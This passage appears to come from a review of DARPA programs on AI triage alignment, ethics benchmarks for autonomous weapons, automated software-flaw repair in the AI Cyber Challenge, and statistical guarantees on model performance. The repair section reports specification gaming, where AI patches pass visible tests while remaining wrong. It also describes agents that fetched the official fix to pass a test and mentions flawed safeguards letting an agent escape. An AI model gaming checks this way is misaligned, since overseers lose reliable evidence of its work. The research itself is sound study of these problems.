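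This method gives the profile to the model as an instruction and does not retrain it, so a different instruction would make it favor the thief again. Cohn and colleagues also tested a second kind of system, which finds earlier triage decisions that fit both the injuries and the desired profile and adapts them to the case.

*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), a triage study from outside the program, introduced an index of how effectively a procedure aligns a model with a given set of preferences. The index can be applied to any preferences, so it does not measure whether the preferences themselves are good.

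### Do people delegate to a machine that decides as they do?

In an early study, Cohn and colleagues showed 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics the decisions of anonymous decision-makers, and asked how much they trusted each one and whether they would delegate to it. The alignment score did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers thought their profiles were too crude, because they had only about 12 answers per attribute and had estimated that they needed 30 to 50.

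The next study used only six questions per scenario but made them clearer by adding estimates of injury severity. It also showed participants the options that the decision-maker had turned down. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for the preference about saving lives, but not for the one about later quality of life. The team then rescored the same data with a method that compares each person's answers with those of a larger group, and found an effect for both preferences. The method is reasonable, but the team introduced it after the first analysis found no effect for quality of life, so that effect needs a new study before anyone relies on it.

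Smith and colleagues ran a pilot with 263 civilians without medical training. Each participant made triage choices, then rated a synthetic decision-maker that had made either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. Matching choices raised the odds of a higher trust rating by a factor of 1.87 (p = 0.02). Some participants also saw explanations. Smith and colleagues concluded that these help, mostly among people who already agree with the AI, but their figures don't support this. The drop in trust without explanations could easily be chance (p = 0.10), and so could the differences between people who agreed and people who didn't.

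The program's evaluation team ran the most relevant test. In McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, the participants were 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured four attributes:

- how much a person weighs patients' moral responsibility for what happened
- how much the person favors patients from their own unit
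- how much the person protects their own safety
- whether the person searches for more casualties or stays with the current ones

The researchers then picked AI profiles that were close to or far from each participant's own, and showed the participant decisions from both kinds and from an untuned AI. When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the untuned one, they delegated to the aligned AI 85% of the time.

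The link between alignment and trust ratings in the same experiment looks much weaker. The correlation was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variance in ratings. The two results are compatible, because a forced choice records even a slight preference and doesn't allow the answer "neither". A medic could therefore prefer the aligned AI nearly every time and still not want to leave patients to it.

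In October 2025, British government scientists at Dstl tested the methods with military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton. The medics first worked through desktop and virtual-reality emergencies, then reviewed the choices of a "lead medic" that was either aligned or misaligned with them. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the design but gives no results.

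### ASIMOV: scoring ethical difficulty

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the solicitation for a two-year program, took its standards from policy rather than from a medic's personal profile, which would be an odd standard for a weapon. It is based on the Defense Department's five ethical principles for AI, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The teams also had to draw on military doctrine, the law of war and rules of engagement, and DARPA called adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work.

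DARPA chose autonomous weapons because it considered them the hardest case. The program funds benchmarks with progressively harder simulated scenarios. It does not build weapons or algorithms to control them. Teams are asked to express their results as readiness levels, modeled on the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

A principle such as "governable" is too broad to test, so each team has to break it into smaller requirements and then into things a program can observe, such as whether a weapon stayed out of a no-strike zone. This takes more judgment than readers might infer from the numbers. The ability to shut down a misbehaving system, for instance, comes under "reliable" in DARPA's examples but under "governable" in the definitions used by a later DARPA-funded benchmark.

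DARPA also set numeric targets for the end of the second phase. A benchmark has to cover 95% of the conditions it is meant to measure and return the correct readiness level in 95% of trials. However, DARPA's worked example of the second target measures only whether scores agree. If 30 of 50 nearly identical scenarios get the same score, repeatability is 60%, so a benchmark that gave the same wrong level every time would score very well.

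In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven performers: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. CoVar's contract was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." A separate group advises on ethical, legal and social implications, partly to bring in views from outside the military.

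*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed public product, a benchmark built with DARPA money. The team, which includes Kitware, followed the ASIMOV plan almost term for term. They broke the five principles into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviors, then 135 observable facts about a simulated flight.

Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on conditions in the simulation. For recognizing vehicles, the conditions are time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and the easiest one sets the score. A flight in the thickest fog on a day without rain therefore rates only 10. The rule avoids giving a drone too much credit for a success, as Diller and colleagues intended, but it also makes a failure in thick fog look like a failure at an easy task.

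The benchmark reports a score, which is the lowest difficulty among the tasks the drone passed, and a confidence, which is the share of tasks it passed. In one worked example, a drone passes tasks of difficulty 30, 80 and 50, for a score of 30 and a confidence of 100%. In a second run, it fails the easiest task, which raises its score to 50 and lowers its confidence to about 67%. A reader who saw only the score would think the drone had improved.

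Diller and colleagues tried the system on a simulated drone that searches for targets such as a mobile radar. They generated 215 configurations, varying the drone's approach, how well the targets were hidden, how many civilians were around, and how near they were. The drone recognized objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in configurations the benchmark rated as easy. The researchers concluded that the drone should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be.

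This is a useful result that a mission-success score alone would have hidden. It is not very surprising, though, because the paper's conditions for engaging a target are about the quality of the identification, and none concerns bystanders. A stronger test would check whether the benchmark correctly ranks this drone against one that has a rule about bystanders. Diller and colleagues did not report the coverage or repeatability that DARPA had asked for, and they acknowledged that breaking principles into observables takes a lot of expert labor.

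The benchmark's levels of ethical difficulty depend in large part on how hard it is to see the scene. The example for the easiest level is an open field on a clear day, and the example for the hardest is a cluttered place in the rain. But some decisions are ethically hard even when visibility is good, such as whether to strike a commander standing in plain view beside a clinic. The simulator can give the drone perfect vision, so researchers could use it to study such cases separately from recognition errors. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), on language models that advise military commanders, treats benchmarks as necessary before deployment but unable to settle what is lawful or who bears moral responsibility.

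### Similarity in place of right and wrong

Both programs measure how closely a decision matches a chosen reference, rather than whether it is the right decision. The reference is a person in one program and a set of policies in the other. This approach has advantages, though philosophers may find it evasive.

Researchers can measure similarity and test hypotheses about it, one of which failed in the first study with medical staff. The approach also leaves room for experts to disagree, whereas a company that trained one set of triage values into a model would be settling a disagreement among medics without telling them. With an explicit profile, a commander can see that an AI favors patients from its own unit and reject it. The person who picked the profile can also be held responsible for that choice.

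*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical, and recommends talking about values instead, because people then have to ask whose values they are. In the Moment largely follows that advice. The criticism applies more to ASIMOV, which promises to measure ethical performance, although its benchmarks can at most measure compliance with the policies they were built on.

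Humans bear less responsibility for a decision the further they are from it. A medic who answers six questions in a quiet room hasn't considered the cases that an AI will later decide in the medic's style. It is also unclear whose profile the AI should use. The studies ask the people who would delegate decisions, but a wounded soldier might prefer a different medic's priorities.

The larger objection is that a similarity score measures how closely an AI matches a medic, not whether the medic's choices are acceptable. An AI that favors its own unit scores as well against a medic who does the same as an impartial AI scores against an impartial medic. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. An AI that treats the less badly hurt of two patients first because of unit or merit may therefore match the medic closely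 while making an illegal decision. Researchers can measure these attributes without endorsing them, and they have good reason to find out how medics really decide, but somebody has to remove unacceptable profiles before an AI uses them. The two kinds of reference could be combined, with law and policy ruling out some choices and a personal profile deciding among the rest. People disagree about who may set those limits.

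Experts can also share the same mistake. Suppose that most medics underestimate internal bleeding in patients who seem calm. An AI that copies them will let some of these patients die, yet its decisions will still fall within the range of the experts' decisions, while an AI that catches the bleeding will look misaligned. Triage mixes questions of value with questions of fact, such as who will survive an hour's wait. It makes sense for an algorithm to match a trusted person on questions of value, but it should be free to do better than the medic on questions of fact, because outcomes can show who was right.

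People's willingness to delegate to an AI doesn't show whether it has good judgment or merely agrees with them. The civilians in the pilot trusted an AI more when it agreed with them, but they knew nothing about triage, so their agreement was little evidence of good judgment. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (2024), participants described automated systems as unbiased more often than they did human staff. Developers who tune an AI to one person's preferences deliberately give up that advantage, real or perceived.

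*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* sets out that a sensible delegator needs to know how accurate an AI's beliefs are and what actions it can take, as well as whether it shares the delegator's values. It finds that trusting an AI with every kind of problem requires nearly perfect alignment and complete trust in its knowledge. Evidence from triage would therefore justify delegation in triage at most. One goal of DARPA's *In the Moment* is a theory of alignment that predicts delegation across domains, and the program's second phase will test that idea. DARPA had planned for that phase to cover mass-casualty events, but according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), it has moved to cybersecurity, where the trade-offs are between keeping data secret, keeping it intact and keeping systems running.

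## 2023 to 2025: AI that finds and repairs software flaws (AI Cyber Challenge)

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a DARPA competition that ran from 2023 to 2025, required AI systems to find and repair security flaws in real programs without human help. Other software could largely check this work, for example by testing whether a program crashed on a given input. The systems quickly became good at the task, but researchers who later read repairs of this kind by hand found that many of those that had passed every automatic check were wrong.

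### The task and the scoring

DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won AIxCC, the earlier contestants worked on simplified programs for a contrived type of computer. AIxCC used open-source software (code anyone can read and reuse) that hospitals and utilities depend on. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023), prizes would total almost $20 million, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would make their technology available.

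The organizers copied real projects and planted flaws in them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyzed the final using the competition's database and the code of all seven finalists. Their group includes organizers and members of three of the teams. A system could submit four kinds of work:

- A proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, earned 1 to 2 points.
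- A patch, which is a change to the code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working, earned 3 to 6.
- A verdict on whether another tool's warning was real earned 0.5 to 1.
- A bundle, which linked the submissions about one flaw, earned up to 7 points if it was right and cost up to 7 if it was wrong.

The points reflected how much developer time each submission would save. They fell by half between the start of a challenge and its deadline, but a valid patch submitted at the deadline still earned more than a proof submitted at the start.

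The organizers also reduced a system's score on a challenge if many of its submissions there were wrong. If *r* is the share that were right, the published penalties fit this formula:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score. One that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. This left teams free to try risky ideas, but it was much more lenient than real life, where a volunteer maintainer would probably stop reading a system's patches if half of them were wrong.

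### How a finalist system works

The finalists built on fuzzing, the standard automatic way to find flaws. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code, and alters those again. Engineers compile the program with extra checks, called sanitizers, which stop it as soon as it makes an error such as reading past the end of a block of memory.

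Fuzzers do badly when a program expects a complicated format, because a random change to a PDF usually produces a file that the program rejects at once. A language model can read the code, work out what the program expects and write a short script that generates valid inputs. It can also flag suspicious places in a recent code change. In most of the systems the two methods helped each other. The fuzzer started from the model's inputs that had nearly triggered a flaw, and in some systems the model received data on which code the fuzzer had reached.

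To measure what the models added, Zhang, Park and colleagues compared the finalists' results with those of plain fuzzing. Under good laboratory conditions, fuzzing found 34 of the final's 63 planted flaws, including 30 of 40 in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Most of these were in challenges based on a recent code change, which gave the systems a hint about where to look.

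Once a system has a proof, a language model reads the crash report, searches the code for the cause and proposes a fix. The system rebuilds the program, runs the proof again to check whether the crash is gone, and usually runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model is given the error and tries again. The winning team ran eight different repair agents and stopped when any produced a patch that passed. The runner-up split the job among four agents and avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Three teams also submitted some patches for flaws they suspected but could not prove.

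### What the systems achieved

In the semifinal, DARPA tested nearly 40 systems on five projects, including the Linux kernel and the SQLite3 database (DARPA, 2024). Seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the final, on condition that they later release their systems as open source. In the final, the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results.

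| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Real flaws patched | none reported | 11 |

The teams patched 80% of the planted flaws they found. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63, so early reports show lower percentages of planted flaws found and patched. The systems analyzed more than 54 million lines of code and submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task. A "task" is any successful submission, including a proof or a verdict on a warning, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. All 11 patches for real flaws were in Java programs.

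Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, took second place and $3 million, and Theori, a US and South Korean team, took third and $1.5 million.

Results improved greatly from the semifinal to the final, but the rules had changed as well as the technology. In the semifinal, a system got credit for a patch only if it had itself proved the flaw, which held back systems that were better at repair than at discovery. The final dropped this requirement and used projects that engineers had already prepared for fuzzing.

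The ranking is also a poor guide to which methods work best. Zhang, Park and colleagues traced most of the gaps in score to systems that broke down. Trail of Bits and Theori both stalled partway through, probably because of a challenge based on the network tool Wireshark, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk. Team Atlanta's system kept running and scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits. Zhang, Park and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied standard techniques could have finished in the top three. The day before the results, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) had instead named a team's grasp of the scoring rules as probably the most important factor, and Theori did lose second place because of its inaccurate submissions.

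### A patch that passes every test and is wrong

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, a programming language used for websites. PHP's range() function builds a list that runs from one endpoint to another, and each endpoint can be a number or text. In range(9.9, '0'), the second endpoint is a digit stored as text. PHP should turn it into a number and return a list that counts down from 9.9.

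The function added up the internal type codes of the two endpoints to decide whether it was handling text. For some combinations of types, the sum gave the wrong answer, and the function tried to read a non-text value as text. The call range(9.9, []), whose second endpoint is an empty list, crashed the program.

PHP's maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. Another plausible patch leaves the sum alone and adds a guard just before the dangerous step, which raises an error unless both endpoints are text. This is how the guard does on the usual checks:

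1. The program compiles.
2. The call range(9.9, []) raises an error and no longer crashes.
3. PHP's existing tests all pass.

But range(9.9, '0') now raises an error too, and any website that relied on such a call would stop working. No test covered that case until the maintainers added one with their own fix, and it is the only check that distinguishes the two patches.

The guard passes the test but does not fulfill the intent behind it. Alignment researchers call this specification gaming when an AI system does it, and they worry about it most in tasks where the right result is hard to determine. Software repair is a small example of the problem that is unusually easy to measure, because the maintainers later wrote tests that captured more of what they wanted. Researchers can hide those tests from an AI agent and count how often it passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones.

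Le and colleagues checked AI-written patches for 112 real flaws in 84 projects against the maintainers' tests. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the tests in only 60.7%, so about a third of the patches that seemed to work failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older model, the figures were 77.7% and 43.8%. The gap between the two rates shrank only from 33.9 to 29.5 percentage points with the newer model. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) reported that none of the recent repair systems checked their patches against tests of this kind.

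One objection is that maintainers' tests can also enforce incidental choices, such as a coding convention, so a good patch can fail just for differing from the maintainers' own. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding and repairing flaws, treats both overly strict and overly lenient checkers as a danger. Overly strict tests probably inflate the failure rate somewhat, but they can't account for most of the problem, because people who read the patches found similar faults.

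### How often it happens

Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two simpler repair agents the 63 flaws from the competition's final, along with inputs that triggered them, and had two experts review every patch that passed the automatic checks. Of the passing patches, 20 of 53 from Claude Code, a general coding agent running an early 2025 model, were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from the other agent. Among finalists with high accuracy, 16 to 21% of patches were wrong. One agent's patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colors along their edges, because each pixel's conversion depends on its neighbors. A patch to a program that unpacks archives rewrote links between files when it should only have checked that they were safe.

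The winners repeated the exercise with ten combinations of agents and models from February 2026 and reported the results in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (Team Atlanta, 2026). The best repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code a year earlier. Even so, about 20% of the best agents' passing patches were wrong. The team sorted 145 wrong patches by type of fault, counting some under more than one type. The most common fault was changing the program's normal behavior, which 55 patches did, while 38 treated the symptom and left the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak. Reviewers disagreed about the correctness of only four.

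Other studies found higher failure rates on harder flaws. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes. It ran each patched program on many related inputs and compared the output with that of a correctly repaired version. On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of cases but solved only 45.3%. A budget five times as large raised the best agent's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) examined thousands of patches that two models wrote for six complex flaws. Only 26% fully resolved the flaw without side effects, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, and about half left a way to exploit it. That 26% shouldn't be read as a typical success rate, because some prompts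 deliberately included wrong information and the team later acknowledged, in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, that its constraints may have held the agents back.

Better checking catches some of these errors. The more accurate finalists tested patches against several proofs of vulnerability, fuzzed the repaired program again, or had a language model criticize the patch. Team Atlanta later had a model choose among patches from different agents without telling it which were correct. The chosen patches were usually better than those of any single agent, and three candidates worked about as well as ten. The team thought a clean fix was easier to recognize next to a clumsy one. Shen and colleagues got much of their accuracy from comparing outputs with a correct repair, which isn't available for a new flaw. A machine-checked proof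 would be a stronger test, though someone would still have to specify what the program should do.

### After the competition

All seven teams released their systems, but few other people could use them at first. Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* (2026) that each system was tied to competition cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They built a common platform to run such systems, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, adopted the platform in April 2026 (Diecks, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, 2026).

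The real flaws from the final also took a lot of work. Woeste reported in *Hack to the Future* that a security firm reproduced 27 of them, more than DARPA first counted. Some turned out not to matter. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library that reads office documents, tell users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so they don't consider such errors security flaws. Software can check whether a program crashes, but whether the crash counts as a flaw depends on what the maintainers promised.

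Some teams went on to find more flaws. By Woeste's count, the team behind FuzzingBrain, a finalist written mostly with AI, found 62 in 26 projects, and maintainers confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, 9 of which had fixes. These numbers show that the approach works outside a contest, though they come from people with an interest in its success. In July 2026, Google announced automated patches for OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects (Kilian and Ingram 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*).

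By then general models had overtaken the specialized systems. When Shen and colleagues ran the top three finalists' systems with up-to-date models, Team Atlanta's solved 48.4% of the tasks, Trail of Bits' 42.7% and Theori's 29.6%, while OpenAI's general coding agent solved 59.2%. Parts of the winning system were designed around the weaknesses of older models. One component, for example, could change only a single function at a time, which is now a hindrance. Repair has also become very cheap. In *CWE-bench*, where agents get no hint about the type or location of the flaw, a Chinese model succeeded 58% of the time at four cents a run. This isn't directly comparable with the $152 per task in the final, which also covered days of fuzzing, but such a low price makes routine use affordable.

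AI now finds software flaws faster than maintainers fix them. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, by June 2026 Anthropic had used its Mythos model to scan more than a thousand projects and had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* describes Patch the Planet, a program OpenAI and Trail of Bits set up that month, in which engineers review findings before maintainers see them. On October 25 the program's public dashboard listed 1,995 findings, 679 patches written and 466 accepted, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 merged changes and found 21 regressions, about one for every six changes, even though human engineers were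 already part of the process. Most of the regressions affected how programs behaved, and none broke a security protection.

AIxCC therefore matters less now as a demonstration that AI can repair software, because general models do this better. Its more lasting contribution is a detailed record of how AI repairs go wrong and a set of realistic flaws with known causes. Knowing which patches to trust becomes more valuable as maintainers receive more of them than they can read.

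### Does it help attackers?

Attackers could use the proofs of vulnerability these systems produce, since each one shows that a flaw is real and how to reach it. Zhang, Park and colleagues acknowledged that someone could adapt the systems to write exploits, but argued that defenders can also use them to repair flaws before attackers find them. DARPA's scoring encouraged repair by making patches worth three times as much as proofs. The organizers also reported the real flaws to maintainers privately and withheld details until a fix was out or 90 days had passed.

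The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that repair keeps pace with discovery, and in 2026 it has not. Attackers can also check their work more easily than defenders can. An attacker can try an exploit on a private copy of the program and see at once whether it works, while a defender's patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Maintainers then have to accept the patch, and users have to install it. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look. The Atlantic Council reported that a version of Mythos turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each.

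AIxCC probably added little to this danger. Its systems were hard for anyone else to run for months after their release, and general models were soon more useful to attackers. The imbalance is a reason to spend more on checking and installing repairs, where defenders are slowest, than on finding more flaws.

### What alignment research can take from it

Companies use ordinary software to confine AI agents, record their actions and protect model weights. A flaw in that software could let an agent escape or a thief steal the weights. Repairing such flaws makes these safeguards more reliable whatever the model's aims, but it doesn't improve those aims.

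The experience in checking AI work is more relevant to alignment, because people increasingly have to judge work that would take them a long time to do themselves. Software repair provides figures on how often a given check misleads them. Le and colleagues also saw agents pass the test by looking up the answer. One with web access fetched the official fix, and another read a configuration file that pointed to it. The researchers blamed the test setup and did not consider the search for earlier fixes malicious, since a human developer would do the same.

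They also warned about the growing practice of training models on records of agents that passed a test. When a wrong patch counts as a success, a model trained on it becomes more likely to write similar patches. On a large scale, poor checks would produce models that are better at satisfying checks than at fixing programs. This is a standard worry in alignment research, and researchers could test it directly here by training one model on patches that pass the ordinary checks and another on patches that also pass the hidden tests.

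None of these studies examined a model's aims. When an agent adds a check where the program crashes but leaves the cause unfixed, it may have failed to find the cause, or it may have found it and settled for a smaller change that would pass. Every study counts both as the same error, but they call for different remedies, because a more capable model would make the first mistake less often and might make the second more often. Two finalist systems had models judge whether their own patches were superficial, but the teams used the answers only to filter submissions. Comparing such answers with the experts' reviews would be an easy way to start measuring how often a model submits a patch that it can tell is wrong.

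## 2024 to 2026: mathematical guarantees on what a model can do (AI Quantified)

DARPA opened AI Quantified (AIQ) to proposals in June 2024 to find mathematical limits on generalization, which is how far performance on tested cases carries over to untested ones. An AI-written patch that passes every test but is still wrong is a failure of generalization. ANSR's logical guarantees cover only rules that someone can write down. AIQ deals with competence in general, such as whether a language model will answer a question correctly, and the guarantees available for that are mostly statistical.

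### The hypothesis and the three levels

DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) points out that generative AI has no mathematics comparable to what engineers use to calculate whether a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it. AIQ's hypothesis is that mathematics can guarantee when a capability will appear, when it will not, and why. Patrick Shafto, the program manager, objected that developers give AI systems quizzes designed for people. A person who answers a question correctly will usually answer a reworded version correctly, but there is no reason to assume this of a model.

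The "when" in the hypothesis refers partly to a dispute over whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, which would make them impossible to predict. In the solicitation, DARPA sided with researchers who attributed the apparent jumps to how tests are scored. Suppose a test counts a ten-digit answer as right only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will score about 11%, one at 90% will score 35%, and one at 99% will score 90%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden leap in whole answers. The leap still matters to users, who need the whole answer, but someone who measures single-digit accuracy can predict it.

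DARPA divided the problem into three levels. At the lowest level, that of single problems, a method has to predict how a model will do on one question from its results on others. One tool DARPA suggested is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how much a function's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on one question, and its success rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points per unit of distance, then it will succeed at least 85% of the time on any question half a unit away. The hard part is finding a suitable way to measure distance between questions, since changing one word, such as adding "not" to an order, can reverse the meaning.

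The middle level covers classes of problems and their combinations. Suppose a model reads maps correctly 90% of the time and interprets orders correctly 90% of the time. If each skill works as well in combination as alone, the model will get both right between 80% of the time (if its two kinds of error never coincide) and 90% of the time (if they always do). A useful theory would have to establish when combining skills leaves the accuracy of each unchanged.

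At the highest level, the researchers start with a class of problems and determine what kind of model suits it. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available language models, would do better at logical reasoning. Ideally, researchers could answer this mathematically from the architecture, before anyone trains the model. AIQ's first 18-month phase covers single problems and classes, and its second covers combinations of classes and the choice of architecture.

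The lowest level has the target of predicting untested results to within 5%. This tests forecasting and does not require a proof. It is also a loose target for systems that must be dependable. If a method predicts a 99% success rate and the measured rate is 95%, the prediction meets the target but understates failures by a factor of five.

According to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a page on a site that tracks federal contracts, the program aims to assess a model's capabilities without access to its internals. DARPA planned to run the evaluations on Llama and at least one other open model, such as Phi-2 or the image generator Stable Diffusion, as stand-ins for proprietary models with a similar design. These open models were already small next to the leading models of 2024, so it is uncertain whether AIQ's results generalize to the most capable systems.

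### How many tests a guarantee takes

Suppose a supply unit wants a language model to turn written orders into drone routes. Engineers pick *n* past orders at random, run the model on them, and ask an officer to mark each route right or wrong. Let *p̂* be the share the model gets right and *p* its true success rate over all orders of this kind. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem from 1963, limits the chance that the sample is misleading by ε or more:

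*P*(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²)

For a margin of 5 points and a 5% chance of being misled, the engineers set ε to 0.05 and the right-hand side to 0.05. Solving for *n* gives ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 738. If the model gets 90% of 738 orders right, they can be 95% confident that its true rate lies between 85% and 95%. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works or how many different orders are possible.

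If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For small *f*, this drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*f*. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, the engineers need about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. No failures in 738 orders would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 250.

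| Aim, at 95% confidence | Random test cases needed |
|---|---|
| Success rate known to within 5 points | 738 |
| Success rate known to within 1 point | 18,445 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000, with no failures seen | about 3,000 |
| Failure rate below 1 in a million, with no failures seen | about 3 million |

An officer who marked one route a minute would need about 25 working years to mark 3 million. For rare failures, the marking therefore has to be automatic, and the guarantee also depends on how accurate the automatic marker is.

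These figures hold only if the orders in service have the same mix as the test orders. Suppose 80% of the unit's past orders were routine and 20% were complicated, and the model got 95% of the routine ones and 70% of the complicated ones right. Its overall rate is 90%. A crisis might reverse the proportions, and the same model's rate would then fall to 75%, below the guaranteed 85%.

Public benchmarks have a related weakness, because their questions are rarely a random sample. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, is a partner in AIQ. NIST's *New Report* (2026) summarizes the agency's own report, which distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, because it also depends on which questions were included in the benchmark. A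 clear difference between two models on a benchmark is therefore not always good evidence that one is better in general.

NIST recommends a statistical model that estimates each AI system's ability together with each question's difficulty. When applied to 22 leading language models, it often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, though it requires more assumptions. It also revealed differences that averages don't show. One set of models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but their answers were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table problem. This consistency matters to someone who plans to ask a question once and act on the answer.

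### Bounds based on how much a model learned

Hoeffding's inequality also applies only if the engineers chose the model before they looked at the test results. If they try 100 versions of its instructions on the same orders and keep the best one, that version may have scored well by luck. To guard against this, they can require the guarantee to hold for all 100 versions at once, which raises the number of orders needed from 738 to 1,659. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions.

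Training is a search through vastly more options. If everything a model learned fits into a file of *b* bits, then training picked one of at most 2^*b* possible files. The same reasoning gives, with 95% confidence:

true error ≤ error on the training data + √((*b* ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*n*)

This is a simple PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Such bounds limit a model's error on new data based on how much the model had to learn from its *n* examples. A model that memorized its examples needs a long file, which makes the allowance under the square root large. The allowance is small for a model that found a short rule, because a short rule is unlikely to fit many examples by accident.

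The bound gives no information once its right-hand side reaches 1, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. This happens when a model has learned roughly three bits per example. If every bit counted, a network with 8 billion 16-bit parameters would need more than 44 billion examples to keep the bound below 1, which is why older bounds of this type were useless for large networks.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, avoided this problem for one important use, the judge, which is a language model that decides whether another model's output is safe. Lamb and colleagues left existing judges with up to 8 billion parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on to adapt them to new safety data, so the bound has to count only the bits in the add-on.

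Ordinary add-ons of this kind, called LoRA adapters, are still too big. On BeaverTails, a set of 300,567 labeled pairs of prompts and responses, they took between 800,000 and 28 million bits. By the simple formula, even the smallest adds 96 percentage points to the training error. The researchers' own version, LoRA-GT, can train as little as one number per layer of the network and round it to two bits. For a judge with 32 layers, that takes 64 bits, plus 16 for a shared scale. Everything it learned then fits into ten bytes, and the formula adds only one percentage point.

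Lamb and colleagues used a sharper formula than this one. On BeaverTails, the bound for ordinary LoRA was 1.000, which does not rule out the judge being wrong every time. For LoRA-GT it was between 0.169 and 0.226, so with 95% confidence these judges get at most 17 to 23% of pairs wrong. LoRA-GT had the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of judge, data set and error measure.

Comparing judges only by their guarantees can lead a buyer to choose the less accurate one. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT had a better guarantee than ordinary LoRA, but its error on test data was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher.

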